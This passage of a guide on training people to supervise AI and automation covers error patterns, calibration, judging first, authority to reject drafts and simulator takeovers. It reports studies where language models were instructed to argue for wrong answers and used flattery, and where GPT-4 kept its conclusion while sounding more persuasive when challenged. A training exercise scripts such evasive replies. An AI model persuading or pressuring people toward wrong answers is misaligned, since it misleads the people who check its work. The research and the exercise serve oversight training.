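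Half of the doctors saw only the suggestions. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The ratings were averages from three other language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received the benchmark figure and the case-by-case ratings together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The case-by-case ratings seem more likely to have helped, since a doctor can't use a single accuracy figure to decide which of six suggestions to doubt.

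An office shouldn't expect the same benefit from its own traffic light. The researchers had put the errors in deliberately, so the three other models were unlikely to make the same ones. But models trained on similar texts may share a real misconception, and the light would then turn green for a wrong answer. A clerk who had learned to trust the light would see two systems agreeing on that answer. The cues are also a tool rather than training, and the trial didn't test whether doctors who had used them did any better once they were removed.

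### Finding the patterns in a system's errors

A traffic light needs other models to judge every case as it comes in. A trainer could instead study the system's past errors, work out what they have in common and teach that. Hussein Mozannar, a computer scientist, and his colleagues developed the best-known methods for doing this automatically. In 2022 they chose individual examples to show to trainees, each of which stood for a neighbourhood of similar cases. Their 2023 method, IntegrAI, produces rules in plain words. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe the approach, which works roughly as follows:

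1. Collect cases with known right answers, and record which ones the AI gets right and which ones people get right.
2. Convert each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. Search for clusters of cases in which the AI and people perform differently.
3. Have a language model describe each cluster in words. Find cases that fit the description but lie outside the cluster, and have the model revise the description to exclude them.
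4. Turn each description into a rule, such as "do not use the AI for linear equations in one variable". Teach the rules and let people practise applying them.

After the training, people became more accurate at classifying images with help from an image-recognition model, but people who answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, did not improve.

Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why it had failed with the language model. One possibility was that the model's errors didn't form any patterns worth teaching. To test this, they defined two measures for a group of similar cases:

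coverage = wrong outputs in the group / all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs in the group / right outputs in the group

A rule with high coverage could prevent many errors. A high error ratio means that people who follow the rule won't reject too many right outputs. Suppose the benefits office has checked 1,000 old drafts and found that 50 were wrong. These invented figures compare three possible patterns:

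| Pattern | Drafts | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant is self-employed | 40 | 20 | 40% | 1.00 |
| The file has more than one document | 600 | 45 | 90% | 0.08 |
| The claimant is paid in a foreign currency | 4 | 3 | 6% | 3.00 |

The self-employed pattern is the best one to teach. The document pattern covers nearly all the errors, but clerks who followed it would have to check 600 drafts to find 45 wrong ones. Most drafts that fit the currency pattern are wrong, but only four fit it, which is too few to be sure it is a pattern at all.

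Stringham and colleagues treated a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one case in three wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo reached that threshold in all five mathematics subjects of the exam they studied, and in two health subjects that accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions. The threshold suits an unreliable model. In an office where one draft in a hundred is wrong, a group of drafts in which one in twenty is wrong would have an error ratio of only 0.05, yet it would still deserve five times as much attention as the average draft. Stringham and colleagues say that lower thresholds may be right for medicine and for very accurate systems.

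### Why teaching the patterns hadn't worked

The patterns existed, so the automated method may have failed to find them. Stringham and colleagues compared the descriptions from several methods with the known patterns, using a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Mozannar's method scored 3.25 at best. Stringham's team considered a 3 risky for teaching because such descriptions often left out something essential. Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better, scoring close to 4 in several tests. An office could try that with its own error log, if someone who knows the work checks the descriptions before anyone teaches them.

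Stringham and colleagues also doubted the way Mozannar and colleagues had measured success, which was whether people answered more questions correctly with the AI's help. Someone may know that the AI is bad at a certain kind of question but use its answer anyway because they can't do any better. So Stringham and colleagues ran a new study in which 20 people looked at 20 exam questions and said whether they would use the AI for each one. The participants then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

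Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. People without advanced training in computer science improved the most. But the participants saw the same questions twice, and no group repeated them without the lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried to recruit paid workers online, but only two of the six in a pilot gave answers that suggested they understood the task.

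The results weaken the first explanation, that poor descriptions were the main obstacle. The new study taught the same automatically generated descriptions that had failed to help in Mozannar's experiment, and this time they helped. The choice of measure probably explains more of the difference, although better descriptions might have helped people more.

The new measure is reasonable for someone who supervises an AI system, because a clerk who can't decide a self-employed person's claim can still hold the draft and pass it to a colleague who can. But the measure leaves out a large part of the job. The participants predicted failures from the question alone, without seeing an answer. A clerk who knows that drafts for self-employed people are often wrong knows which files to open, but still has to find the errors.

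People also applied the rules to cases where they didn't belong. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Where accuracy fell, people seem to have matched questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. A lesson on a pattern should therefore include cases that seem to fit it but don't. For the benefits clerk, one might be an employee who mentions having once been self-employed. Trainees can then practise deciding whether a rule applies, which is evidently a separate skill from knowing the rule.

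### Practice with the answers

A lesson on error patterns teaches people what someone else has concluded from the system's record. People might also learn these patterns by working with the system themselves. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn that way in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using an assistant whose unreliability was about as easy to detect as possible.

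Participants in the four experiments answered 30 questions on physics, probability, general facts and logic, each with two options. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the experiments with AI advisers, the researchers had secretly instructed a language model to argue for a particular option. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right option every time with one group and the wrong option every time with another. Some of the experiments had a third group, for whom it was right half the time. The last conversation tested how much influence the model still had.

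When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded people 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so there is no evidence that anyone could tell them apart. An assistant that is always wrong on two-option questions is useful to anyone who spots the pattern and picks the other option, but people without feedback kept taking its advice.

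The questions were so hard that other students, in an earlier check, got only 47% of them right on average, slightly worse than chance. Participants therefore had little knowledge of their own to compare the advice with. This makes the experiment a better model of a clerk who has never decided claims by hand than of one with twenty years' experience, who would surely notice a run of absurd drafts. Unlike a simple gauge, the assistant could also argue. Conversations with it were much more persuasive than simply stating its recommendation, and flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with success.

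Feedback worked mainly by lowering trust. People relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In the experiment that also used human advisers, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%. Trainers can therefore expect many newcomers to trust the system too much at first, and a training session made up mostly of correct outputs won't reduce that trust.

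Even with feedback, the participants seem to have learned something fairly crude. In the first experiment, reliance on the assistant that was right half the time was between that on the other two, but most of the comparisons were too uncertain to separate it clearly from either. The participants also did not become noticeably better at telling good arguments from bad. An assistant's record changed their reliance about as much when it only stated its recommendation as when it argued for it, so they may have learned only how often the assistant was right. That is enough when an assistant is always right or always wrong. But the supervisor of a system that drafts 95% of its decisions correctly needs to recognize the incorrect 5%, and five rounds of feedback are far too few to learn that.

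Practice should therefore group cases by type, so that trainees can see where errors concentrate. A clerk who reviews twenty drafts for employees and twenty for self-employed people, and sees separate results for each group, can learn that the system is good at one and bad at the other. If the same forty drafts are mixed together and given a single score, the clerk mostly learns how often the system is wrong overall. This suggestion combines research on error patterns and feedback, and none of the experiments described here tested the combination.

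### Learning how sure to be

Feedback can also teach people about their own judgement. A supervisor who is too sure about a draft won't open the payslip before approving it or ask a colleague before rejecting it. Psychologists call people well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, meaning they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an attempt to teach this by example. Three hundred beginners looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells, learning the right answer after each. They then practised with an AI system that was right about 94% of the time and showed them its judgement after they gave theirs. Finally, they judged new cells without feedback or AI.

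The experimenters showed the same AI's output in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were cautious because the system had learned from human judgements. Another group saw probabilities adjusted to match the AI's true accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. The third group saw only its verdict in words.

At the start, people in all three groups were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities learned to be less extreme. Its average calibration error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' barely changed. All three groups became about three percentage points more accurate, with no clear difference between them. People who saw the cautious probabilities mostly learned to be less certain in general, and did not become better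 than the others at telling the cells apart.

Being less certain could still help a benefits clerk, who might then ask for a second opinion more often. But the display worked by making the AI look less reliable than it was. Participants took the final test without the AI, so the results couldn't show whether they would later reject the AI's correct answers. A trainer who uses such a display would have to tell trainees the system's true accuracy before they start work.

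The paper also cites earlier findings that giving people only the right answer after each judgement does not improve their calibration. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues did learn from such answers, but they were learning how far to trust somebody else. To learn how far to trust themselves, trainees probably need a summary of many judgements, such as "You were 90% sure of thirty drafts, and you were right about twenty-one of them." A reliable summary often takes 100 or more cases per person.

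### Why work provides so little feedback

Ordinary work gives supervisors too little of the feedback that would teach them to distrust a bad assistant. A clerk who rejects a correct draft finds out almost at once that the effort was wasted, because deciding the claim by hand gives the same answer. But a clerk who approves a wrong draft usually hears nothing, since the claimant may not appeal, or the appeal may go to another department eight months later. Because clerks see more of their false alarms than of their missed errors, they learn to reject fewer drafts.

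When a task has no single right answer, trainers can use the shared judgement of several experts as feedback, but they should tell trainees where that feedback comes from.

The random sample of claims that experienced staff re-decide can fill part of the gap if the office shares the results with clerks. Each clerk's own results would contain too few errors to learn from. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong and clerks catch half of those, so that about 1 approved draft in 200 contains an error. If the office re-decides ten approved drafts a month for each of its forty clerks, it will find about two missed errors a month, and each clerk will hear about one of their own roughly once in twenty months. It makes more sense to show every missed error to all forty clerks. They should review the draft before learning what was wrong with it, because otherwise the exercise becomes another warning.

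### When the supplier updates the model

Error patterns go out of date just as practice items do, and they can change a lot from one model to the next. Stringham and colleagues found that, on one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five patterns that met their threshold, together covering 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, had one, covering 11.2%. For a trainee who had memorised all five, most of those rules would have been outdated after a switch to GPT-4o.

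The office can check the old patterns with fairly little work by running saved cases through the new version. If the system still gets one self-employed claim in three wrong, the chance that it gets ten such claims right in a row is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%. Ten correct drafts are therefore good evidence that the pattern has weakened, as long as the supplier didn't use those cases to fix it. New patterns are harder to find because nobody knows which cases to try. Finding them takes a fresh random sample, and until the office has one, the trainer should tell clerks that the list of patterns is provisional.

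General checks stay useful for longer than lessons about one version's error patterns. Comparing a wage with the payslip, for example, will still be worthwhile after an update, whichever claims the new version gets wrong. It therefore makes sense to teach the checks as permanent skills and the patterns as temporary advice about where to use them most, and to label each pattern with a date and version number.

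The office also has to tell clerks when a pattern no longer applies. Clerks who have learned to set aside every draft for a self-employed person and decide the claim from scratch may never look at those drafts again. If an update fixed the drafts, the clerks would have no way of finding out and would go on doing the work by hand.

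## Practising disagreement with the system

Clerks who find something odd in a draft may still approve it. They may suspect they have misread the file, since the system was right about the last two hundred claims. The draft may also give a convincing reason for the odd figure. Rejecting a draft takes a quarter of an hour while other claims wait. If the office counts late decisions but never traces wrong ones, approving is also safer for the clerk.

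### How often people give up a right answer

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged skin lesions, hotel reviews, news headlines and other material. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When people had chosen the right answer and the AI advised the wrong one, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

The opposite mistake was more common. When the AI was right and people had chosen the wrong answer, they rejected its advice 66% of the time. They rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, which gives a *d′* of only about 0.43. They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. A course that only taught people to stand firm would make this worse, so the exercises have to teach them to decide from the evidence whether to change their answer.

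Other supervisors accept wrong outputs without noticing that another source disagrees. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and generally followed the more reliable one. When the two were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people who follow wrong advice usually haven't checked the other source, rather than checking it and dismissing it. However, the students were told about the conflict and the exact reliabilities, with no passengers at risk, and supervisors rarely get such a clear choice.

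### Judging first

In the simplest exercise, trainees write down their own answer, and how sure they are of it, before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait thirty seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

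When the AI was wrong, people using the three slower designs accepted its choice of ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. People without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the slower designs recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than waiting.

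Accuracy over all questions was almost the same with the slower designs (57%) as with the faster ones (56%). These averages imply that people using the slower designs did about five points worse when the AI was right. They still seem to have been better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, with a *d′* of roughly 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the faster designs, by the same rough arithmetic.

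The slower designs took more effort to use, and users rated them as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). Users also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences weren't statistically significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A trainer who judges this exercise by a satisfaction survey may therefore drop it even if it helps people handle the system's errors.

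Doctors also seem to benefit from judging first. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study, both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Physicians' deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The account gives no figure for the effect of order. Deference, which *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) defines as giving an AI's recommendation more weight than one's own assessment, is sensible when the recommendation is good.

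*Judge first, then ask*, an online training module, describes a more direct comparison by Agudo and colleagues, with 150 participants and a simulated AI. When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its advice were right nearly twice as often as those who saw the advice first, but they did worse than that group when the AI was right.

An office could go further and keep the person's judgement separate from the AI's. In the procedure Berger and colleagues recommend, a person and the AI each decide a case, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. By their calculation, this would have been 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But where the AI was wrong, the procedure would have been about 12 points less accurate, because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. The second person rejected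 the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time.

When the AI is right in 77% of cases, the gains on its right answers outweigh the losses on its wrong ones only if accepting a wrong answer is less than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one. In the benefits office, accepting a wrong answer may be ten or thirty times as bad, so the procedure would probably do harm. Going by these datasets, it would also need the second person in between 22% and 49% of cases.

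### Arguing for the opposite answer

In the next exercise, trainees argue against their own choice, so those who want to approve a draft write the best reason to hold it, and vice versa. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a version in which people read the two arguments instead of writing them. The 192 participants answered two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed an answer to each question, then discussed it with a language model that had answered three of their four questions correctly when asked directly. Before that discussion, half of them read the model's arguments for both options.

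Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Participants who read them moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when it was wrong, though the second result comes from an unplanned analysis and needs replicating. Participants as a whole scored 71%, less than the 75% they would have got by accepting the model's original answers.

The experiment also shows a limit of judging first. Participants all committed to a guess before the conversation, yet the probability they gave the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% on average after it. Their guesses were right only 55% of the time, so most people had little knowledge behind them. Similarly, the Columbia study found that medical students deferred more to wrong advice than experienced doctors did. The study's lead author, Orson Xu, says in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary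 based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it. This is another reason to have trainees decide claims by hand first.

Showing people two answers doesn't always make them consider both. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave lay people a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been due to chance. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Unlike in the two-option experiment, both answers could be wrong. Having trainees write the opposing case themselves might make them take it more seriously, though neither study tested that.

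Trainees should also name the evidence that would change their decision before they look for it. A clerk might write, "If the February payslip shows the same payment, I'll accept the refusal." This could help because research can strengthen a wrong belief. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to spend about twenty minutes researching each of 48 questions after seeing a model's answer. They became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of the freelancers also had a list of research questions written by the same model, and they did no better (73% correct, against 74% without the list). Trainees should probably choose the test themselves, since a system that has misunderstood a case may also suggest the wrong things to check.

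### When the system argues back

Trainees also need practice at disagreeing with a system that defends its output. The module *Judge first, then ask* describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a working paper by Randazzo and colleagues, who analysed 4,339 prompts that 72 management consultants had sent to GPT-4. When the consultants checked facts or challenged an answer, the model's replies became more persuasive in style. The replies included apologies, corrections and further analysis, but reached the same conclusion. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". The module doesn't report how often the consultants gave in. They used a model from 2023, so newer systems may respond differently.

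Questioning a system can still help. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer after the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of them, people had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model's replies in that conversation supported the right answer. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions won't work if a model's mistakes are consistent or if it is good at hiding them.

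Trainees should ask the system where it got a figure, not whether it is sure, so that they can open the document it cites. If they still disagree, the module's advice is to leave the conversation and go to the original source or a colleague. A changed answer isn't evidence that the new answer is right, since the system may have changed it only because somebody objected.

### A ten-minute exercise

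This invented exercise combines the four kinds of practice. The limit for housing benefit is again €250 a week, based on normal gross pay without one-off payments. A March payslip shows €1,300, including €300 of "additional pay". The system counts the full amount, calculates €300 a week and drafts a refusal. The employer says in a letter that the extra €300 was a one-off payment of arrears, and it doesn't appear on the January or February payslips. Normal pay is therefore €1,000 a month, or about €231 a week, so the claimant qualifies.

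In the version where the refusal is right, the letter says the extra pay is regular overtime, and all three payslips show it. Trainees do the two versions some weeks apart, with different names and amounts, and don't know which one they have.

1. Minutes 0 to 3: The trainee reads the file without the draft, then writes down a decision, the weekly figure it depends on and how sure they are, as a percentage.
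2. Minute 4: The trainee names one fact that would reverse the decision and says where in the file it would be.
3. Minute 5: The instructor shows the draft, and the trainee chooses to approve or hold it.
4. Minute 6: The trainee writes one sentence in favour of the other choice.
5. Minutes 7 to 9: The instructor plays the system and defends the draft with the three replies below, one a minute. The trainee may reopen the file at any time. Trainees who approved the draft hear the case for holding it instead.
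6. Minute 10: The trainee makes a final decision and again writes down how sure they are.

The instructor reads these replies word for word:

- "Our rules use gross pay, and the payslip gives gross pay of €1,300."
- "You are right to ask about the additional pay, and I apologise for not explaining it. I have reviewed the calculation, and the weekly figure is still €300."
- "This claimant has already waited five weeks. Similar drafts have been correct in 98% of cases."

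The first reply is true but leaves out the rule on one-off payments. The second sounds cooperative but adds nothing. The third may also be true, but it gives a reason to hurry and no reason to think this draft is right. Trainees can't tell from the tone whether a draft is right, because the same replies are used to defend the correct draft in the twin.

The debrief takes about five minutes. Before revealing the answer, the instructor asks which reply made the trainee least sure and whether it pointed to anything new in the file. If the trainee's confidence fell from 90% at the start to 60% at the end and they opened no other document, the wording of the replies caused the drop. The instructor then asks whether the trainee looked for the fact named in minute 4, and what they found.

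The instructor waits until then to explain the right decision. In the version where the draft is wrong, trainees do well if they hold it and can cite the letter. In the twin, where the refusal is correct, they do well if they approve it, or if they hold it at first, find the overtime on the earlier payslips and then approve it. An instructor who praised only firmness would teach trainees to resist correct refusals. No experiment has tested the exercise as a whole.

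### Work procedures and training

Buçinca and colleagues distinguish between forcing people to think at the moment of a decision and teaching them to make better decisions later. They cite medical studies in which the first approach was more effective. The experiments on judging first and reading both arguments belong to the first approach, because they measured people while the procedure was in place. None of them tested whether people still judged first after the procedure was removed, so clerks who judge first in training may still open the draft first at work.

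To test for a lasting effect, an office could give half its clerks several weeks of this practice and then return everyone to the ordinary screen. A month later, it could compare the two groups' missed errors and false alarms, and check the logs to see who still opened the file before the draft. Until someone runs this test, an office that wants clerks to judge first should have the software hide the draft until they have entered their own decision. Hiding the draft for every claim would lose much of the time the system saves, so it makes more sense for the types of claim where errors are common or costly.

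Skitka's report includes a short test of training. The 144 students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, which they knew were always right. An automated aid announced events and told them how to respond, but it missed six events and gave six wrong directives. One group learned that they could verify the aid's directives, and a second learned that they must. A third also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

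People given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to verify and 2.59 for those who received the training. The training reduced these commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, while the order to verify had no significant effect. The training had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because a directive gives people an occasion to check, which they don't get when the system misses an event. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen didn't help either.

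This is a better result than most warnings have produced. Still, the trained students followed 43% of the wrong directives in the same session, and Skitka doesn't report whether they also ignored more of the right ones.

### Adding a second person

Half of the crews in that experiment had one student and half had two. Pilots and co-pilots were both responsible for monitoring, but pairs made about as many errors of each kind as students working alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilots could press the buttons. To prevent a commission error, a co-pilot had to look up from the problems, notice the conflict, speak and persuade the pilot in time. The results don't show which step they failed at. Skitka cites earlier research in which people put in less effort when they shared a task.

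A related NASA study with real pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. It did not test pilots working alone, so it can't show whether a second pilot reduces this bias.

Trainers should have pairs practise speaking up as well as monitoring. In one version of the exercise, two clerks judge the file separately and write down their decisions before they talk. The junior clerk speaks first, and the other has to respond to the evidence before deciding. An office that uses two reviewers at work should also keep their first judgements separate, as EU law requires for remote biometric identification. Otherwise the second reviewer may just approve the first one's judgement.

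### Authority to reject

Trainees who have learned to disagree with the system also need permission to act on their disagreement. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a manager's signature, everyone will need a stronger reason to reject one. A better rule lets any clerk put any draft on hold immediately, without anyone's approval. Overturning the draft decision can require a second person, who should have a deadline because the claimant is waiting.

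When few drafts are wrong, most rejections will be mistaken even if clerks are good at the job. If 1% of 2,000 drafts are wrong, clerks trained on course B will reject 14 of the 20 wrong drafts and 99 of the 1,980 right ones, so about 88% of their rejections will be mistaken. At fifteen minutes each, the 113 rejections will take about 28 hours, on top of the 100 hours needed to review all the drafts at three minutes each. A quota based on the 100 hours alone penalises clerks for every rejection, including the correct ones.

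Those mistakes can be worth making. Suppose a clerk thinks there is a probability *p* that a particular draft is wrong, and *k* is again the harm of a missed error relative to a false alarm. Approving the draft has an expected cost of *pk*, and holding it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Holding is therefore better when:

*p* > 1 / (*k* + 1)

If *k* is 30, the clerk should hold any draft with more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. If *k* is 10, the threshold is about 9%. A clerk who is 90% sure that a draft is right should still hold it in both cases. An office that treats the resulting false alarms as poor work encourages clerks to pass drafts they should hold.

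The office should therefore reward a justified rejection equally, whether or not it proves right. A rejection is justified if the clerk gave a specific reason, the file supported that reason at the time, and the clerk had made any quick check that could have settled the matter. Whoever assesses the reason should do so before learning whether the draft was right, because people who know the outcome tend to judge mistaken rejections too harshly and give too much credit for lucky ones.

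Rewarding clerks for the number of drafts they reject would be a mistake, because they could hold every draft and copy the same reason into each form. The office should also look at each clerk's false alarms over several hundred drafts. A clerk who gives plausible reasons but has far more false alarms than colleagues probably needs more practice at checking.

These rules rest on judgement, because none of the experiments described here gave participants a manager to answer to or penalised them for delay. The closest was a possible £6 bonus in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, which made no significant difference to accuracy. The bonus rewarded ways of questioning the model that worked when another AI imitated them, which is very different from protecting someone who delays a payment for a good reason.

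Managers should take part in at least one training session in which a trainee holds a draft for good reason, the draft turns out to be right, and the manager has to respond in front of the group. If the manager asks why the claim was late before asking what the trainee had found, the group will probably remember that longer than the written policy.

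## Practising takeover in simulators

A driver or pilot who disagrees with the automation has to take over at once, often within seconds and before knowing what went wrong, whereas a clerk who rejects a draft can set it aside and decide the claim again from the documents. Learning to take over in traffic or in the air would be dangerous, so trainers use simulators, and researchers have tested some of their training methods.

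### Six steps

A takeover is easier to teach and score when the trainer breaks it into steps. Suppose a car is driving itself through roadworks and begins to follow the old lane markings towards a barrier.

1. Recognise that something is wrong. The driver sees the barrier getting closer, although no alarm has sounded.
2. Secure the immediate situation. The driver puts both hands on the wheel and brakes gently.
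3. Work out what the automation was doing. The driver checks whether it is still steering and what speed it is trying to hold.
4. Assume control, and make sure the automation is really off.
5. Stabilise. The driver brings the car back to a steady speed and position without swerving.
6. Diagnose. Only now does the driver think about the old markings and whether to switch the automation on again.

People easily skip step 3. In some cars, turning the wheel switches off the automated steering but not the cruise control, so a driver who believes they have full control may feel the car speed up. The officer in the F-18 shootdown made a similar mistake about automatic mode.

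Diagnosis comes last because it takes time and attention. Pilots learn a similar rule, "aviate, navigate, communicate", which means keeping the aircraft flying before doing anything else. People need time to catch up with the system before they take over, a point Bainbridge made about process plants and Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) make about transport in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*. Fright also slows people down. In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots with stronger startle responses were slower to respond to sounds in a side task.

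The order is a teaching aid, and none of the experiments below tested it as a whole. It does not fit every takeover, since a driver one second from the barrier has to steer first and work out the rest afterwards.

### A familiar emergency in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies regularly, but often in a form they can predict. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams, published in 2013, that made the emergencies less predictable. In a realistic 747 simulator, 18 working Boeing 747 pilots faced a stall (in which the wings lose lift), wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure.

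All 18 pilots responded correctly to emergencies presented the way pilots practise them, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they hadn't met in training. The same people flew both versions, so a general lack of skill can't explain the difference. But the new versions were both unexpected and unfamiliar, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers didn't report checking how surprised the pilots were.

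According to Geven, ordinary drills don't let pilots practise recognising an emergency in its many forms. If the instructor has already said that an engine will fail, the trainee doesn't have to recognise the failure. A pilot can therefore pass every drill without practising this skill.

According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed in 2009 after the crew met an unexpected stall and wrongly pulled the control column back, overriding the automatic protection.

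### Practice with surprises

A later Dutch experiment tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots, with an average of about 17 years in the job, flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. If one engine loses power, the other pulls the aircraft to one side. The pilot can correct this with the control surfaces above about 80 knots. Below that speed, air flows over them too slowly, and adding power on the good engine makes the aircraft roll further.

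Each pilot practised for about half an hour, in 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each type of failure several times before moving to the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail. For them, the type of failure changed after every two runs, and the side, timing and wind also varied. After the first run of each pair, they learned what had failed.

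In the main test, all the pilots took off from a new airport. One engine gradually lost power during takeoff, and later the rudder became much weaker. The pilots had practised both failures separately but hadn't practised landing with them, which required either keeping up speed or using little power.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
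| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average power on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure, when pilots did so | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |

The difference in landings is convincing even with ten pilots in a group (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.005). The pilots with varied practice were no quicker to name the engine failure, so timing the diagnosis alone would have shown no benefit from the training. They did better because they understood how power and speed affected the aircraft, whereas three pilots from the other group added power as they lost control, which made matters worse.

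Varied practice didn't make the pilots better at handling surprises in general. In a separate test, the airspeed display began to read too low, a fault neither group had practised. The two groups took about equally long to identify it and rated it about equally surprising. Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies. This result suggests that such strategies carry over to new situations governed by the same principle, such as the effect of uneven power, but not to every emergency.

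The pilots took the test shortly after the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted a month. The experiment also combined unpredictability with variety, so a trainer can't tell from it which mattered more.

### Takeover requests in cars

Researchers have studied training for drivers of automated cars mostly in cars that alert the driver to take over. In a car with Level 3 automation on the Society of Automotive Engineers scale, drivers may do something else while the car drives itself, as long as they take over when it alerts them.

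One simulator experiment compared drivers who had no preparation for takeover requests with drivers who had read a description of one, experienced one, or both. Preparation helped more at the first takeover than at a later one. This resembles the AutoCAMS result for missed alarms, where people who had only been warned caught up once they had experienced a failure. Trust in the automation rose in every group after use, and drivers with no preparation trusted it most both before and after.

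In a Japanese experiment, drivers learned to calm down when they heard the request to take over, look around carefully and then take control smoothly. They steered better during takeovers, and kept their position in the lane slightly better, whether they had trained in one block or in several spaced sessions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, compared three kinds of training, each given to 16 new drivers. The first group learned only how to use the system. The second also discussed real crashes, the system's limits, distraction, and the driver's responsibilities and legal liability. The third had the same lessons as the second and then practised taking over. They learned to look up and scan the surroundings, switch off the automation, and watch the traffic while choosing a manoeuvre. They rehearsed this four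 times and heard after each attempt how fast and accurate they had been.

In the test, the car signalled each driver to take over four times, with 6 or 10 seconds' notice, before roadworks or thick fog. Until then, the drivers did sums or a memory task on a screen.

| Compared with drivers who learned only how to use the system | Lessons | Lessons and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take over | 0.85 seconds shorter | 0.82 seconds shorter |
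| Average distance from the lane centre | No clear difference | 0.11 metres less |
| Workload, on a scale from 0 to 20 | No clear difference | 2.4 points lower |
| Trust in the automation | No clear difference | No clear difference |

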